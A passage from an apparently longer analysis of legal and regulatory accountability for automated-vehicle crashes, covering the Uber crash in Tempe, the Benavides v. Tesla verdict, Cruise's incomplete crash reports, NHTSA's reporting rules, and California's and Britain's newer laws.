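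The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, its simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which its system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed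 its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes, and the two systems then ran together.

### What the records could and could not settle

This reconstruction was possible because the car logged its classifications and predictions, the kind of high-level decisions that IEEE 7001 requires systems to log at level 3 of its scale for investigators. A log of speeds and brake commands would have shown that the car failed to stop, but not that the software had lost track of which way Herzberg was moving.

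Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the data and, at its request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The group that examined the automation included an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff and a Volvo director. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, which matched, but only Uber had data on how the system classified what it detected. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. As in aviation, this gives companies less reason to withhold information.

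The records were most damaging to Vasquez. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet drivers used to report software problems, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. She also said that her personal phone was in her purse, but video showed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it low in the centre console. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash.

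None of this shows what was on the screen she was looking at, because the console was out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on that phone, on the passenger seat, while she read messages on a work phone on her knee, in a program that Uber employees used (Newsday, 2023). If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but part of the distraction came from her job.

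The video of the road was also misleading. Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, which makes it seem that no driver could have seen her sooner. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much brighter than it looked in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. According to Smart Cities Dive, Sheila Polk, a county attorney who reviewed the case, also thought the video was probably inaccurate and recommended that an expert analyze what a driver would have seen.

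### What the NTSB found about Vasquez and Uber

Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road where the crash happened on the next lap. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

The NTSB counted a driver's time to react from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened. The radar had detected Herzberg earlier, but the car was then leaving a curve, so the NTSB did not assume that a careful driver would have seen her. Stopping took about 2.1 seconds, so a driver who began to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

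Uber had made that attention less likely by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017. Before then, one person watched the road and the other noted anything unusual. Uber gave both jobs to the driver, reasoning that the new tablet made note-taking easier and that it could run more cars this way. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

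Uber also filmed every driver but rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible breach. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The group had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

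The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car.

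### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within eleven days of the crash (The Express Tribune, 2018). *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that their lawyer did not disclose the terms. The settlement resolved the matter for the family, but it also meant that no civil court would decide how far Uber was liable.

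The criminal case went first to Polk's office in Yavapai County because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once run a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (quoted in WAMC, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County to decide whether to charge Vasquez (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Her decision on Uber came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture.

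In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty (DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020)). Street safety campaigners objected that the case left out her employer, the carmaker and whoever had designed the road (Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020)). The complaint about the road had some basis, because the central reservation had a decorative brick surface that looked like a footpath, beside signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

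On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", according to Newsday. The plea ended the case before a jury could weigh her conduct against Uber's.

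Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company had to explain its design and management to the NTSB in detail. But the NTSB could only recommend changes, and the prosecutors, who could seek punishment, charged only Vasquez.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only if she had little control over the failure and took more than her share of the blame. She probably had more control than that. Unlike the supervisor of the linen carts, she had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and her training covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. She knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. She was there because the software was unfinished and Uber expected it to fail.

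The monotony of that drive cannot explain everything either, because the programme began to stream before the driver reached a public road. She had therefore arranged at least a source of distraction before the drive could dull her attention.

Her defenders can answer that the drive was one of many. The NTSB attributed her inattention to automation complacency, the decline in watchfulness that sets in when a machine rarely fails. It wrote of monitoring automation that "humans are very poor at this task". A later section covers the experiments. Uber asked one person to watch a car drive the same 11-mile loop again and again, at night and alone, and made her the main safeguard in an emergency. The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and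 blamed complacency in Uber's management as well as in Vasquez.

Visual Expert, a human-factors analysis of the case, goes further and argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by showing how badly people supervise automation and then naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. That is too strong. People are worse on average at supervising machines than at driving, but that does not show that Vasquez was unable to watch the road more than she did. The NTSB's evidence supports the narrower criticism that the label "probable cause" singles out one of several failures. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but so would software that remembered where Herzberg had been, and Volvo's own braking system might well have done so. Uber was responsible for the last two failures.

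Vasquez was therefore not a scapegoat in the sense of an innocent person who takes the blame for others, and she had good reason to expect some penalty. The crumple zone describes her case better as a claim about proportion. A probation sentence is mild for a death, but it followed nearly three years under a homicide charge, and no manager who removed the second person or left the recordings unwatched faced any charge. Convicting her did not require prosecutors to clear Uber. (Newer laws, discussed in a later section, give more protection to the person in the seat.)

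Uber's later changes also show how much of the problem it could have fixed itself. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

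## Benavides v. Tesla, 2025: a jury divides the blame between driver and maker

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which no court ever did for Rafaela Vasquez and Uber. It found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of its driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

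### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. He had Autopilot on and was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight. He dropped the phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a T-junction in Key Largo, with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee's car went straight through at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her.

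Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The 2019 car checked this by sensing whether the driver's hands were turning the wheel slightly. If McGee ignored its warnings, he got a "strikeout", which switched Autopilot off until he put the car in park and then back into drive. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) reports that McGee had owned the car for only three months but had 23 strikeouts, one of them during the fatal drive.

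### Why McGee's admission did not end the case

McGee never disputed that he was at fault. According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), he testified that controlling the car was his responsibility even with Autopilot on, and that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had already settled a separate suit by the victims.

McGee's testimony established what he had done wrong, but Tesla's liability depended on whether the car was defective and whether the defect helped cause the harm. Florida juries may divide responsibility for a crash among its causes by percentage. Tesla could avoid all liability only if the jury found that the car had no relevant defect or that McGee was the sole legal cause.

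Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. In the first, jurors compare the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. In the second, they decide whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. Under both tests, jurors must consider the state of the art when the company made the car, not at the time of the trial.

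### The claims and Tesla's answers

The plaintiffs' first complaint was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In the manual, Tesla told them to keep to divided highways with limited access and no cross traffic, but nothing in the car enforced this. The plaintiffs wanted geofencing, which uses a map to block a feature outside approved roads. Tesla replied that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. Tesla considered the Cadillac a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The comparison shows that Tesla followed industry custom, which counts in its favour under Florida law, but also that geofencing was feasible.

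The second complaint was about attention. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation. It argued that McGee was driving the car himself, because for at least the last 20 seconds he had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. But the same evidence helps the plaintiffs, because it means the attention check was satisfied while McGee was looking for his phone. According to Tesla, only four models at the time monitored the driver with a camera. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described Autopilot's check on drivers as weak for a system with such permissive limits.

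The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked for the Tahoe. Tesla's best answer was that no car in 2019 could have avoided the collision at that speed. Automatic brakes were then designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and making them respond to objects off the road would have caused false alarms. This is a good defence of the brakes, but it does not answer the geofencing complaint that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. The difficulty with that complaint is showing that Autopilot's availability caused the crash, since McGee drove the road every week and might have reached for his phone in any car.

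### Marketing that McGee had not heard

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people (Michigan Public, 2025). The judge, Beth Bloom, had also cited statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the cars had "superhuman sensors" and that Autopilot was safer than a human driver. Tesla told viewers in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Reporters later revealed that Tesla had staged the footage.

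Tesla objected that McGee had never heard or read Musk's statements and knew that the car would not stop for a stop sign. But the consumer test asks what an ordinary buyer would expect, so McGee's own beliefs are not decisive. Bloom admitted statements about Autopilot in general as evidence of those expectations, but excluded statements clearly about future, fully self-driving cars. She did not let the jury use the marketing to justify punitive damages, because it had no proven link to this crash.

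That compromise seems sound, though it leaves the causal claim unproven. If Tesla's marketing makes drivers in general too trusting, that affects whether the design was safe for them, but proving that the marketing made one man look for his phone is much harder. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that McGee trusted Autopilot to prevent such a crash because of Tesla's marketing. He may well have expected the car to brake for an obstacle while knowing that it ignored stop signs, but he could have formed that expectation from three months of driving it.

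Claims about marketing alone do not need a crash. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) allowed owners to sue as a group over Tesla's statements about full self-driving, without deciding whether those statements were misleading. Two months earlier an arbitrator had ordered Tesla to refund $10,600 to a customer who never received the self-driving features he had paid for. (Britain restricts such marketing by statute, as a later section explains.)

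### The missing collision snapshot

Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, including what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui trace what happened next from court records and interviews.

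- About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day.
- At some point somebody at Tesla probably deleted the copy on its servers, according to a Tesla software engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team.
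- For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.
- In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could start a software update and destroy the evidence.
- That October he searched a forensic copy of the computer's memory instead, in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

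Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

The hacker turned the data into a video of what the car had detected. The car registered the Tahoe about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and it planned a path straight through the place where the couple stood. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said in a podcast that the car had registered the end of the road several seconds ahead and projected drivable space into the wilderness beyond.

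Each side said the video proved its case. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been looking. The plaintiffs argued that the car detected the danger and gave no warning. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds, too little time for a driver to react and stop, so Tesla's argument depends on what McGee could have seen earlier, such as the signs and reflectors at the end of the road. In the plaintiffs' favor, a rough calculation suggests that hard automatic braking from 170 feet could have cut the car's speed by more than half. Tesla answered that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and was not connected to the brakes.

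The trial therefore needed the record, as the investigation in Tempe did, but the route to it was very different. The NTSB asked Uber for a playback and got one. The Benavides family needed a lawsuit, a police force that had kept the parts for five years and a hacker who knew how to read them. The car had recorded the kind of detail that IEEE 7001 asks for, yet for years the only party able to read it was the defendant. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. The problem is not confined to Autopilot either. In another Florida suit, over the death of a 19-year-old woman, Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family accused Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests. (Companies must also report some crashes to NHTSA, which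 the next section takes up.)

### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury first put a value on the harm, regardless of who caused it, and Tesla owed 33 per cent of that amount. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the breakdown between the victims.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
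| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

McGee was not a defendant in this trial, so the verdict did not oblige him to pay the other 67 per cent. An earlier settlement determined what he paid the victims, and the amount is secret.

The jury assessed punitive damages against Tesla alone, and they make up more than four-fifths of what the company owes, although it was assigned a third of the fault. To award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the judge defined as conscious disregard for people's lives, safety or rights. Cummings thought that the jury was punishing Tesla for covering up data. If so, the jury went beyond the rulings of the judge, who had decided that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages,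 though she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the handling of the data influenced the jury.

### The appeal

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it asked Bloom to overturn the decision, order a new trial or cut the award. She refused in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

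The punitive award is the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided earlier in 2025, a Florida appeal court refused to let the family of another man killed in an Autopilot crash seek punitive damages, because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Before the trial, Bloom distinguished that case because it appeared to lack evidence of what Tesla knew about the dangers. Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases was much the same.

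Even if the award survives, Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which puts the cap at $387 million and leaves the $200 million punitive award intact. Tesla uses only its own share, which puts the cap at about $128 million and would reduce the total it owes to about $170 million. Tesla points out that on the plaintiffs' reading, a company 1 per cent responsible for $300,000 of harm could owe $900,000 in punitive damages on top of $3,000 in compensation. The plaintiffs' reading has some logic too, since a driver's recklessness doesn't make a company's recklessness less serious. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of its compensatory share, which would make the total about $85 million.

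Business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that companies will abandon safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others. That is a real risk where a feature prevents more crashes than it causes. But a maker that never pays for foreseeable misuse has less reason to prevent it. The plaintiffs also mainly demanded limits on Autopilot, which Tesla could have adopted without withdrawing it.

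### What the verdict means for other drivers and victims

A jury's verdict does not bind other courts. This jury assigned percentages of fault without giving reasons, so other courts cannot tell which of the several claims about defects and inadequate warnings persuaded it. Bloom's rulings carry more weight because they explain why a reasonable jury could blame a level 2 system for a crash the driver admits causing, but other judges need not follow them. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would guide federal trial courts in its three states, though Florida's own courts have final authority over Florida law.

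The verdict shows that a driver's responsibility for a crash is not always a complete defence for the manufacturer. That defence had worked well for Tesla until then. By August 2025 the company had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases before trial. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in California in 2023, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

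Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and the same division of blame could leave their families without compensation. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most states would award nothing to a driver who was 67 per cent at fault. Benavides Leon and Angulo could recover damages because they were bystanders.

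Much will also depend on the record of each crash. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Such a finding does not automatically clear the maker, since McGee had also overridden part of the system, but it gives a jury good reason to put more of the blame on the driver. The car's age also matters. Tesla could tell the Miami jury that few 2019 cars used cameras to monitor drivers, but a maker will find that harder to argue about a newer model if such cameras have since become common.

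## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: an incomplete account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her and dragged her along the street. She survived with serious injuries. The robotaxi had no driver to share the blame. Most of Cruise's legal trouble came from what the company left out when it described the crash to regulators.

General Motors (GM) owned about 79 per cent of Cruise, which had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report is the fullest account of the case, and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which wrote a technical analysis. Cruise (2024) filed both documents together with a state regulator.

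### Why the car moved again

At 9:29 p.m. the woman crossed 5th Street against a red signal and paused in the left-hand lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in the next lane in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped briefly, then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

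Cruise's software determined the car's response to a collision partly by which part of the car was hit. A frontal impact with a person triggered an emergency stop. A side impact was classified as less severe, so the car would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic. The software distinguished front from side impacts using the position at which it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying face down, hidden from the car's lidar except for one leg that was bent up towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and directed it to pull over.

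Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its digital map, so it drove on to find another place to stop.

Cruise's software got the pedestrian's location wrong and never detected that she was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. It also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but unlike in Tempe, this made no difference, because after a collision the software treated any small object as a possible pedestrian. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software wrongly identified as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

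Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Exponent also thought the car might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan did, but this seems doubtful. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that the car travelled about 75 feet between the two impacts, and that it could have stopped in about 50 feet even if it had taken a full second to react and braked no harder than it did afterwards. It did not brake in time because it did not expect her to enter its lane, which Exponent lists as a contributing factor.

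### What Cruise told each audience

Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and by 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. Cruise briefed its first regulator four hours later.

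| Audience | What Cruise said or showed at first | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit her, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | From a *Forbes* article on 6 October that quoted a city politician |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | A video call on 3 October in which the picture cut out, then a written report without the dragging | From the full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
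| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting on 3 October with a video that may have frozen | From another government agency, by 16 October at the latest |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call on 3 October that did not mention it | From a video that came with Cruise's written answers on 19 October, if not from the press |
| San Francisco's transport, fire and police departments | The full video on 3 October | From watching it |

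Cruise gave its worst account of the crash to the press. Early stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders were intent on correcting them. When they learned of the dragging, they decided not to change the company's statement. For hours afterwards, staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

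Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and wait for their questions. Before the NHTSA call, its deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case it came up. During the call, the engineer's home internet connection failed while the video was playing. NHTSA did not ask about the movement, and nobody at Cruise mentioned it.

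Accounts conflict about what Cruise showed the DMV at the meeting an hour later. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled showing the full video, with glitches. The DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic search of the engineer's computer did not establish which account was right. The CPUC's analyst swore that Cruise never offered her a video. The Cruise employee who called her says she declined one, and company messages from before the dispute support his account.

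The connection worked that afternoon, and city officials watched the video as many as six times. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath and got a direct answer. So the video could inform people if it played properly and they had time to study it. A Cruise lawyer on the NHTSA call wrote afterwards that the picture had cut out before the car moved again. Anyone on the call could have told NHTSA about that movement in one sentence. A frozen video would not count as transparency under the draft of IEEE 7001.

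### The law firm's account and the company's admission

NHTSA's rules also required a written report within a day, with details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to lawyers who knew about it. The final version had small wording changes but still left out the dragging. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for news, and the reply covered only the woman's condition. He then repeated the first account and added that there were no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in a report in early November, after GM urged it to.

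Quinn Emanuel blamed these failures on poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, and was unlikely to try to hide from one agency what it had sent to another. But there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

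The investigators interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that GM was also the law firm's client. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Cruise accepted the conclusions and promised to act on all the recommendations.

Cruise later admitted to more than its lawyers had found. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged it with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for that charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, since Quinn Emanuel wrote mainly about the briefings and the charge concerned the written report. A company may also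 admit intent because a trial would cost it more. Still, the admission deserves more weight than the lawyers' finding because it went against Cruise's interests, whereas the finding served them.

Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, thinks most large technology companies would probably have been less open than Cruise. That may be true, but it supports enforcing the reporting rules more than it supports excusing Cruise.

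### What it cost the company, and who paid

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Days later Cruise stops driverless service across the US. |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars. |
| December 2023 | Cruise cuts 24 per cent of its workforce. |
| By January 2024 | Twelve people have left over the affair or since the crash, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. |
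| 2024 | Cruise settles with the CPUC for $112,500. |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to a consent order with NHTSA and a $1.5 million penalty. |
| November 2024 | Cruise enters a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and pays a $500,000 criminal fine. |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi service. |

Cruise had first offered to pay the CPUC $75,000, when the possible fine was $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA also fined Cruise $1.5 million, for the incomplete crash reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*, 2024). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of the deferred prosecution agreement, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

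The three payments come to about $2.1 million, less than a hundredth of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay in the Benavides case. Losing the permits harmed Cruise much more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in California. The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. It doubted that the cars could respond safely to pedestrians, and it considered the omission itself a danger, since a regulator cannot judge whether cars are safe without knowing how they behaved.

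NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2025. By then, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving systems were on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency had counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. In each case the car had taken evasive action.

Prosecutors announced no charges against any individual at Cruise. An investigator on the case said that the agreement held the company "and its employees accountable", but the only defendant was the company. Some employees did lose their jobs, and prosecutors counted this in Cruise's favour when they agreed to defer the case. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. (Britain has since created specific offences for withholding safety information, which a later section covers.)

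### The Standing General Order

NHTSA requires crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. The order applies to the makers of cars and driving systems that it names and to operators of driverless fleets, but not to individual drivers. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines.

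| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Level 3, 4 or 5 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, of more than $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, of $1,000 or less, where the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | No report | 15th of the next month |

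The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

This version took effect on 16 June 2025. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the previous version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update on the tenth day. Now they must send updates only if they have materially new information. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Cruise knew about the dragging well before its first report was due, so more time would not have made the report more honest.

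NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of level 2 crashes in which a car is towed away but nobody is hurt and no airbag opens. The European Transport Safety Council criticised this change in *US weakens crash reporting requirements for vehicles with Level 2 assisted driving* (2025). NHTSA argues that it seldom learns anything useful from minor crashes. But a crash that leaves a car undrivable is not always minor, and any defect that caused it could kill someone in a later crash.

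### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports and updates them monthly, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. To withhold any of the narrative, a company must mark the exact words and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects most to the redaction of narratives, because researchers and the public use them to understand how a crash happened. The Cruise case supports the objection. The other fields in the crash report could show that a driverless car had struck a pedestrian, but the narrative was the natural place to say that the car had then dragged her. Redaction is less serious than Cruise's incomplete account, though, because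 NHTSA still sees the full text.

In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged for now while planning a regulation to make it permanent. The current version otherwise expires in April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency counts 106 companies under the order and expects more than 9,000 submissions a year. It rejected proposals for independent checks on the reports, saying that checks would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

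Those comparisons do not always catch errors quickly. NHTSA acknowledges that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labelled level 2 systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse. In the Cruise case, the agency found the omission because it had also asked for the video. If a company had sent only a misleading narrative, the omission might have stayed hidden for longer. The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these reports alone.

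### California's notices to driverless-car companies

Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has allowed them to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, which controls its permit. The statute does not set a fine for each notice, so the DMV decides any penalty.

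The notices give the DMV an account of a car's behaviour that the company did not write, which the agency lacked in October 2023. But an officer has to observe the violation to issue one, and no officer saw the Cruise car drag the woman. The first police and firefighters arrived several minutes later and found her pinned under the stopped car.

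## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and the UN rules of 2026: responsibility moves to the company

California sends its notices to manufacturers because a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Britain goes further and will hold a company responsible for the driving even when a person is behind the wheel. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024, that person is immune from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself. Two sets of UN rules that governments adopted in June 2026 also put the main duties on manufacturers. They cover whether a vehicle is fit for the road and leave each country to decide who is liable under civil or criminal law after a crash.

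### Three roles

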